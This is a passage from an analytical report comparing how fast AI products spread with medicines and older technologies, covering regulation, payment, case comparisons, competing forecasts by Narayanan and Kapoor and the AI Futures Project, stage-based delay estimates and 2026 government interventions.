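Regulators set the earliest date a product can go on sale, but how widely it is used after that depends mostly on other people. The FDA authorised the eye test quickly, for example, but hardly any patients have had it. Rules can also arrive at roughly the same time as the technology. According to the California DMV, a 2012 law required it to write regulations for self-driving cars, and those covering public use took effect in April 2018. Waymo had taken the drivers out of its test cars near Phoenix only five months earlier, so the six years of rule-making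 probably didn't delay it much.

How much of a delay is due to regulation depends on whether required trials count as regulation. For drugs, regulation looks like a small part of the total if it means only the months of review. But companies might not run the trials if nobody required them. The gallbladder surgeons didn't run trials, and neither did most hospitals that bought AI scribes. If required trials count, regulation is the main cause of delay for drugs, including those that AI designs, though some of that time would be well spent under any rules.

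### Software delivery

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so it can spread quickly. About half of American doctors were using OpenEvidence two years after its launch. The eye test is software too, but a clinic needs a special camera to run it. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives the camera's price as about $15,000 to $22,000. At Medicare's rate of about $45 a test, a clinic that tested 300 patients a year would need 13 to 20 months to pay for the camera alone.

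The word "software" covers three situations that have little in common apart from cheap copying.

Chatbots, OpenEvidence and the early coding assistants are tools that one person can start using alone. The user can run them on a device they already own, doesn't need anyone's permission, and can stop the same day if the tool disappoints. All three reached half of their intended users within three years of launch, by at least one survey or company count.

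**Some tools are added to an installed system**, such as the sepsis alert and the scribes that write into Epic's records. One decision by a hospital covers thousands of staff, so the number of hospitals with the tool rises quickly, while the share of doctors who use it or visits where it is used rises more slowly. The speed also depends on hospitals having already installed electronic records, which took much longer.

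**Systems that take over a legally protected decision.** The law normally reserves diagnosis and prescribing for licensed professionals and driving for licensed drivers. The eye test, the renewal service and Waymo's cars therefore needed a public authority to accept a machine in that role, and someone had to be responsible for its mistakes. In California, a company removing its drivers had to provide $5 million in insurance or a bond and self-certify that its cars could handle the roads, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Waymo Gets Green Light For Robot Cars In California; No Humans Needed*. The campaign group thought this amounted to "simply trusting Waymo". None of the three systems has come close to half-use.

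Liability differs along the same lines. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence or signs a scribe's note remains responsible for the result, so the vendor can sell widely while taking on little of the risk. Digital Diagnostics and Waymo take on most of the risk themselves. This may be one reason they have expanded more cautiously, but both also need hardware, and we can't separate the two effects from the table alone.

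A product can move from one situation to another. Doctronic's software could discuss a medicine with a patient in 2023 without special permission, but needed a waiver to renew the prescription. OpenEvidence began as an app that doctors downloaded themselves, and is now partly an addition to an installed system because it links to Mount Sinai's patient records. A single date for "AI in medicine" would average events that happen years apart.

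### Changes to other people's work

Electronic records best support the idea that a technology spreads slowly when many people must change how they work. Keyhole gallbladder surgery is the main evidence against it. Four in five general surgeons learned to operate from a video screen within about four years, even though this was a bigger change than typing a note.

Rewards may explain the difference. Surgeons who retrained kept their referrals, whereas hospitals bought computers that saved insurers money. How much the work changes may therefore matter less than whether the people who must change it get anything in return. This would also fit the case of the English stroke nurses and their feeding tubes. It doesn't fit sacubitril/valsartan, which required little of anyone except whoever paid for it.

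Coding agents also complicate the idea, because the need for other people to review code didn't delay their adoption but did limit what it achieved. A forecaster who looked only at uptake would miss that limit.

This explanation accounts for more cases than the other three, but it is also the easiest to fit after the fact. Nobody has measured how much work each technology displaced or added, so someone who knows that uptake was slow can easily judge the change to have been large. A proper test would count the people who have to change their routine, and identify who pays them for it, before any uptake figures exist.

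### Which parts of the medical delay recur

Balas and Boren estimated that a finding takes 6.3 years to get from publication into reviews and textbooks. That stage has almost disappeared for AI; people tried ChatGPT without waiting for textbooks to cover it. Even the eye test, which followed the medical route closely, took only two years from authorisation to enter the American Diabetes Association's standards of care, in 2020, according to its maker, Digital Diagnostics. Its early inclusion doesn't seem to have increased its use much.

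Payment delays recur where insurers pay. Chatbots, OpenEvidence and the renewal service avoid insurers, but the eye test waited nearly four years for a national Medicare price, longer than the typical wait for a new drug in Europe. The missing price can't have been the whole problem, though. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* recommended billing the test under an older code for eye photographs, for which Medicare allowed $64.03 in 2019. If insurers accepted those claims, clinics could earn more per test before it had its own code than afterward.

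Long trials recur when the AI's product is itself a treatment, as with rentosertib. The eye test needed only a trial of accuracy.

Shortages also recur, though not always of people. Britain lacked therapists, software teams lack reviewers, and Waymo needs cars and depots. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants five times its present fleet of about 4,000. According to Hong, Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October to help fund its expansion, its first loan of this kind. Waymo also opens city by city, much as new drugs reach European countries one at a time, long after a single authorisation.

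The need to decide again for each patient has survived the change of technology almost intact, from mammography to AI scribes.

AI products can change faster than anyone can test them, a problem with no close equivalent in medicine. A drug trial stays relevant for decades because the molecule stays the same. Epic, however, had replaced its sepsis model before many hospitals had absorbed the criticism of the first version, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down was out of date within a year. Waiting for good evidence is therefore less useful for AI than for drugs, unless testing gets faster.

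### Limits of the comparison

Fourteen cases are too few to separate the four explanations, which tend to occur together. Most of the products that needed no authorisation were also software, cheap, and easy for one person to try. Electronic records and keyhole surgery are exceptions, but each is a single case with its own history. A different choice of cases might favour a different explanation.

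Successful products are over-represented in the table, which omits Cruise and the hospital algorithms and chatbots that were shut down without anyone recording their uptake. Researchers have counted how many promising laboratory discoveries in medicine came to nothing, but nobody has a similar count for AI products, so the speed of the successful ones doesn't show how likely a product is to succeed.

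The table also mixes units (shares of women, operations, hospitals, doctors and miles), and changing the unit can reverse a verdict, as it does for scribes. Company figures may have no denominator. Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported 950 million monthly users for Google's Gemini chatbot in July, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports 1 billion by October. We can't tell from either figure what share of any group uses Gemini, or for what.

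Even the dates depend on which event is counted. Digital Diagnostics dates the billing code for its eye test to 2019, but clinics could not use it until January 2021. The table uses Waymo's public opening in October 2020, but Waymo (2020) says that 5 to 10 percent of its rides earlier that year were already driverless, for a private group under non-disclosure agreements.

Seven cases have a half-use point with at least a rough date: the vaccine, dexamethasone, coding tools, OpenEvidence, chatbots, keyhole surgery and electronic records. Their median delay is about two years, counting from first use, or from the trial result for dexamethasone. The eye test, Waymo and sacubitril/valsartan had not reached half-use when last measured, and leaving them out makes adoption look faster. Including them as "longer than three years" raises the median to nearly three, and adding the slow or abandoned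 products missing from the table would raise it further.

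## Forecasts for advanced AI in regulated and unregulated sectors

In seven of the fourteen cases just compared, half of the group came to use the tool, with a median delay of about two years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. The two figures are compatible because half of a group can start using a tool long before it changes an economy. But a forecaster has to decide which parts of the longer delay better technology could remove.

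### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes what a model can do from what a product does reliably. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The essay argues that the legal tasks easiest to score, such as sorting requests by area of law, matter least to the profession. Preparing a court filing matters far more, but it is harder to score because reasonable lawyers disagree about the right answer. Forecasts have the same weakness. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

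Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They infer that safety strictly limits how fast AI spreads, often through regulation, and they use Epic's sepsis alert to show what can go wrong with complex models.

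The sepsis alert performed badly, but it is a poor example of slow diffusion, since it reached hundreds of hospitals within about three years with no published independent test. Safety concerns slow a product only if someone must authorize it before people use it. The FDA must authorize an autonomous eye test before a company can sell it, but nobody had to authorize the sepsis alert.

The third premise is that organisations change slowly even when nothing dangerous is involved. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and then changed how they hired and trained workers. Each organisation also has to work out many such changes for itself, because much staff knowledge is unwritten and privacy rules limit what organisations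 can share.

Slow adoption also slows the technology itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because engineers could collect realistic data only as fast as they could safely put cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable products to develop more like self-driving cars than like AlphaZero, and Waymo's record fits that expectation.

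They describe "decades" as their median outcome and give no probabilities. The forecast is also partly a recommendation, since they want firms and governments to keep people in control of AI and expect market pressure to help. If firms and governments choose otherwise, the forecast could be wrong even if all the claims about factories are right.

### The case for a shorter delay

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, however, only 17 percent of physicians used AI to help with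 diagnosis, so the 76 percent probably reflects a more enthusiastic sample or a looser definition of use. Even so, the 17 percent is five points higher than in the previous survey, after a rise from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024 that Narayanan and Kapoor made fun of.

Competition could also force cautious organisations to hurry. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might out-compete everyone else. This is plausible for office work, where customers can change suppliers, but less so where a company can lose its permits after one accident, as Cruise did.

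A related argument is that AI workers need less reorganisation than machines did. Lawyers already know how to give paralegals tasks, so the AI Futures Project thinks a system with similar abilities would fit into the office almost at once. *Lab vs. Life* similarly suggests that AI might adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies required firms to adapt jobs to them. OpenEvidence partly supports this, since doctors adopted it without any change to their hospitals. But lawyers remain responsible for their paralegals' mistakes, so the time AI saves them would depend on how much of its work they still have to check.

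AI might also handle its own installation. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, points out that computers spread slowly partly because companies needed an IT department, security experts and special software. A sufficiently capable AI could provide all of these and even plan the staff's training. Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, considers regulation the main obstacle to this. Vendors still use people for much of this work. OpenAI, for instance, has sent engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. AI could take over the engineers' work sooner than it could persuade a hospital's lawyers to sign a contract.

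New firms could avoid reorganisation. Investors are already talking about buying dental practices and accounting firms and rebuilding them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this may be hype. If AI-based firms started with 1 percent of a market and the ratio of their share to the old firms' share doubled every year, they would still need six to seven years to reach half the market. They would also need the same licences as the firms they replaced, so a new clinic would face the same FDA rules as an old one.

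Some critics think average uptake is the wrong thing to forecast. The AI Futures Project cares most about use by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and expects the companies to use AI to build better AI. These companies face little regulation and know the tools well. If AI research sped up enough, the resulting systems might overcome other obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. The evidence so far is mixed, since METR tentatively found a speed-up at Anthropic, while Google reported no significant speed-up of its own.

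*AI is Not Normal Technology* mainly disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of comparison, arguing that AI resembles search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years, more than electricity or the personal computer. It also concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. The two sides therefore disagree less about how fast institutions will adopt AI than about whether a gradual change could still be unprecedented.

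### Their answers, and the evidence from 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished deployment, which makes a capability available to users, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that instant release had probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also said their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself, though they doubted that better technical design could overcome obstacles outside the AI.

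Programming has since provided a better test, because AI is strong at it and few regulations apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has greatly shortened the building stage. They cite Demirer and colleagues, who found that a huge increase in code led to only 30 percent more releases. A 2019 review found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, so even instant coding would leave much of the job to do.

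Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that companies had blamed on AI. New York State asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made them because of AI they were already using. These figures are weak evidence about diffusion, partly because employers may not want to report AI as a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI mostly reduces hiring, and they cite Federal Reserve research in which employment of software engineers grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

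Programming supports their claim about effects more than their claim about adoption, since developers adopted coding agents quickly. In a note on Anthropic's internal data, Narayanan writes that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster. He predicts the same pattern in other office jobs, because people will keep the tasks that are too hard to specify.

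Whether he is right depends on why people remain involved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a team must understand what it delivers because it is accountable for it. But accountability doesn't always require a person to check each decision. Waymo's passengers ride without a driver, and the company answers for crashes. A software firm might likewise accept responsibility for code nobody had read if failures were rare and cheap enough to insure. Cars took a long time and a lot of money to reach that arrangement, but it could come sooner for a program that can be tested a million times overnight.

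In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of deployment, but they treat the delay as less fixed than before. They call finding a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, only the starting point, and ask whether drug testing can become faster, what prevents more testing by computer simulation, and which regulatory institutions need reform. They also object to the resistance to self-driving cars, given the evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. A forecast that regulated sectors will always be slow, based on the 2025 essay, would not match their current position.

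### Two centuries of other technologies

Economists have estimated delays for many technologies at once, which gives a much larger reference class than medicine. Comin and Hobijn (2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

This lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, so it is not comparable with a lag that ends at the half-use point. Records of arrival are often missing, so the economists estimated the date from the shape of the growth curve. Use of a new technology grows fastest soon after it arrives and then slows, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. An American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788, and the curve suggests that the United States adopted steam shipping in 1813, a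 lag of 25 years.

A draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), reports an average lag of 47 years between a technology's invention and its arrival, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so few individual lags are close to the average. The lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates as implausible, including some that had technologies arriving more than ten years before their invention.

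Later researchers added technologies and got similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, gives 41 years for 31 technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before arrival in a country |
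|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Kidney transplant | 1954 | 14 years |
| Liver transplant | 1963 | 19 years |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 years |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 years |

The paper's summary gives a lag of 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the detailed results, in which the only two technologies invented after 2000, 3G and 4G, took 7 and 2 years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years (unrelated to the 17-year medical figure), so the summary probably refers to that longer period. The lag also depends on what counts as the invention. Electric cars appear slow to spread because their lag is measured from a 1973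 General Motors prototype, decades before they sold in large numbers.

Fink and colleagues also fitted trend lines to the lags, which can be used to estimate a lag for AI. For a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT, their line for advanced economies gives a lag of 10 years. Their line for the world, using only inventions since 1990, gives about a year and a half, but it depends on three generations of mobile network, each of which replaced a system people already used. The estimate depends far more on the choice of line than on anything about AI in the calculation. The actual lag was close to zero, since people in many countries could open ChatGPT on the day of its release.

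The historical record is a weak guide to when AI will arrive in a country, but it suggests that the kind of technology matters more than the country. The technology alone explains about 58 percent of the variation in lags, and the country about 28 percent. Transplants and personal computers arrived after similar delays, so a simple division between medicine and everything else would have predicted their lags badly.

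### Forecasts with dates

Forecasters have published many predictions of when AI will gain new capabilities, but far fewer of how quickly people will use them. Alexander gives one of the clearest forecasts of use. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will be under 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it will be under 10. His reasoning, which he admits is rough, is that personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to common in most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster.

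Alexander also gives a 50 percent chance of AI with those abilities by 2034 and a 25 percent chance by 2027. Adding his median gap to 2034 gives 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge jobs. The median of his combined forecast is probably later, because either part could run over its median by more than it could run under. If the two parts are independent, the chance of capable AI by 2027 and a gap under three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. But they may well be linked, since a breakthrough that brings capable AI early could also help it spread.

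AI doing half of all jobs is a much stricter test than half of workers using an AI tool. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* assumes that use of AI agents will take about 2.6 years to grow from a tenth to half of its eventual level. That could happen while nearly everyone who uses them keeps their job.

Forecasts about society also have a worse record than forecasts about the technology. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, published predictions for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his technical predictions strikingly accurate and his social ones wrong even in direction. They say Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is a reason to use wide ranges.

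### Adding the stages

A stage model divides a delay into steps that happen one after another. If the steps take t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ years, the total is:

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

If AI speeds up a step that takes time t by a factor of s, it saves t × (1 − 1/s), which is less than t however large s is. Every other step takes as long as before.

Balas and Boren's figures make a simple example. They estimated 15.6 years from a trial's publication to half-use, of which 6.3 years went on getting the evidence into reviews and textbooks. An AI that read every new trial and told doctors about it immediately might remove that stage completely:

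15.6 − 6.3 = 9.3 years

Removing the knowledge stage would cut the delay by 40 percent, but doctors and patients would still take 9.3 years to act. Doubling the speed of that remaining stage would save 4.65 years, nearly three-quarters as much. Doing both would cut the delay by 70 percent, to 4.65 years.

Real stages can overlap, as in the COVID-19 vaccine trials, and speeding up a stage that overlaps with a longer one may save no time. Stages can also affect each other. A doctor who hears of a trial from a trusted assistant during a visit might act on it sooner than one who reads about it in a textbook, so the 9.3 years might shrink too. It might instead grow if doctors had been using the wait for reviews to get used to the idea. A stage can also fail, in which case the delay never ends.

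### Four estimates

The table below applies the model to four kinds of AI in the United States. Each forecast is in years, counted from when a company has a system that does the task well in tests or, for the drug, from when it chooses the biological target. The central guess comes first, followed by a low and a high one. The forecasts are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, and they assume the product eventually succeeds.

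| Product and end marker | Evidence | Permission | Purchase and payment | Climb to half-use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software: half of office workers use it weekly | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (0–1) | 3 (2–9) | 3.5 (2–10) |
| Hospital paperwork: AI drafts the notes for half of visits | 0.5 (0–1) | 0 | 1 (0.5–2) | 6 (3–10) | 7.5 (3.5–13) |
| Autonomous diagnosis: half of eligible patients have the test | 2 (1–4) | 0.5 (0.25–1) | 3 (0.5–4) | 10 (4–20) | 15.5 (5.75–29) |
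| AI-designed drug: half of eligible patients take it | 10 (6.5–14.5) | 0.5 (0.5–1) | 1.5 (0–3) | 6 (1–12) | 18 (8–30.5) |

The low totals assume that every stage goes quickly, and the high totals assume that every stage goes slowly. Either would be unlikely if the stages were independent, but a government in a hurry or a public scandal could affect all of them together.

**Office software.** The low estimate for the climb in adoption comes from coding tools and OpenEvidence, which took about two years to reach half of their users. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* found a slow growth rate in company surveys, which implies a high estimate of about nine years. By the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 35 percent of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs every week, so 3.5 years looks reasonable for a new product aimed at office workers. The date would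 come sooner if software could install itself and pass a security review without help, and later if token prices were high or clients' rules prevented data sharing. Measuring the time to reach half of suitable work, instead of half of workers, would probably lengthen the estimate more than any of these factors.

**Hospital paperwork.** American Medical Association surveys suggest that half of physicians will be using AI for notes or billing by some point between mid-2028 and early 2031, about 5.5 to 8 years after AI scribes came into use in 2023. Doctors often leave the software off, so AI should take longer to reach half of visits, and the central guess is near the end of that range. The low figure would require most hospitals to copy Cleveland Clinic's compulsory-style roll-out, which included training and targets. Insurers could slow adoption by refusing to pay more for longer notes. A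 vendor that added diagnosis to its scribe could also bring the product under FDA rules, and the permission column, now empty, would then need a figure.

In autonomous diagnosis, the company behind the AI eye test took seven years to get from its founding to its trial, but a developer today could start from a model that already reads images. The FDA took three months to review the eye test, and national payment took nearly four years. The forecast for how long adoption will take is mostly guesswork, because under half a percent of eligible patients had had the test by 2023. Its central estimate of 10 years is a little shorter than the 12 that colorectal screening needed after its guideline. The total forecast is close to Balas and Boren's 15.6 years, but this doesn't confirm either figure, since both rely heavily on American screening.

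The permission stage makes up about 3 percent of this estimate, so abolishing FDA review would barely change it. Letting patients take the test at home for a few dollars could remove most of the payment stage and speed up adoption. The estimate would be longer if one well-publicised missed diagnosis led insurers to withdraw coverage, and some tests would probably never reach half of patients.

The central estimates for an AI-designed drug follow rentosertib's actual and planned dates, with about two years from target to first human trial and eight more to the application for approval. The low estimate uses the five years that HIV drugs spent in trials in the 2000s. If AI designed the molecule instantly, the total would fall from 18 years to 16. Halving the eight years of trials would save four years, so faster testing, a question Kapoor and colleagues raise, matters more here than better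 drug design. Trials that short would probably require a laboratory measure that predicts patients' health as well as viral load does in HIV. After approval, a cheap pill with an obvious benefit might reach half of patients within a year, as dexamethasone did. An expensive one with a small benefit might take more than a decade.

### Governments can change the delay

In the table, the permission column has the smallest figure for every product, but governments can alter the other columns too. During the pandemic, advance orders and emergency authorisation helped to get the Pfizer vaccine out within a year, and a waiver let Doctronic start renewing prescriptions in Utah. Both exceptions removed waiting time that the usual rules would have imposed, without improving the technology. Utah granted its waiver on much less evidence than the vaccine had.

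Governments can also stop a product that needed no permission when it went on sale. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In the same month an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but stated that this was not a licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

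Thirty days is short compared with a delay of several years, and would add about 2 percent to the central estimate for office software. The withdrawal matters more, because it came after customers had started to use the models. Drug regulators usually make companies wait before the first sale, when no patient yet depends on the product. By the time a government orders an AI model withdrawn, thousands of other companies may already have built it into their software, including tools that draft hospital notes or help to design drugs. A single decision could therefore interrupt work in all four sectors in the table, even those with no regulator of their own. Firms that see this risk may keep a second supplier or avoid depending on the newest models, which would slow adoption a little even if no government issued another such order.

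Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome some of this power. Their original essay cites the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading may have played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. In his 2026 note, Narayanan suggests that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement are a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power thresholds. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to influence regulation, with officials using it to write policy and advanced systems helping to cut red tape. A forecast for any sector therefore includes a guess about politics. The delay for an autonomous diagnostic system could shrink by years if states copy Utah, or become indefinite if they reserve diagnosis for licensed humans, and neither outcome would be much evidence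 of how good the software was.
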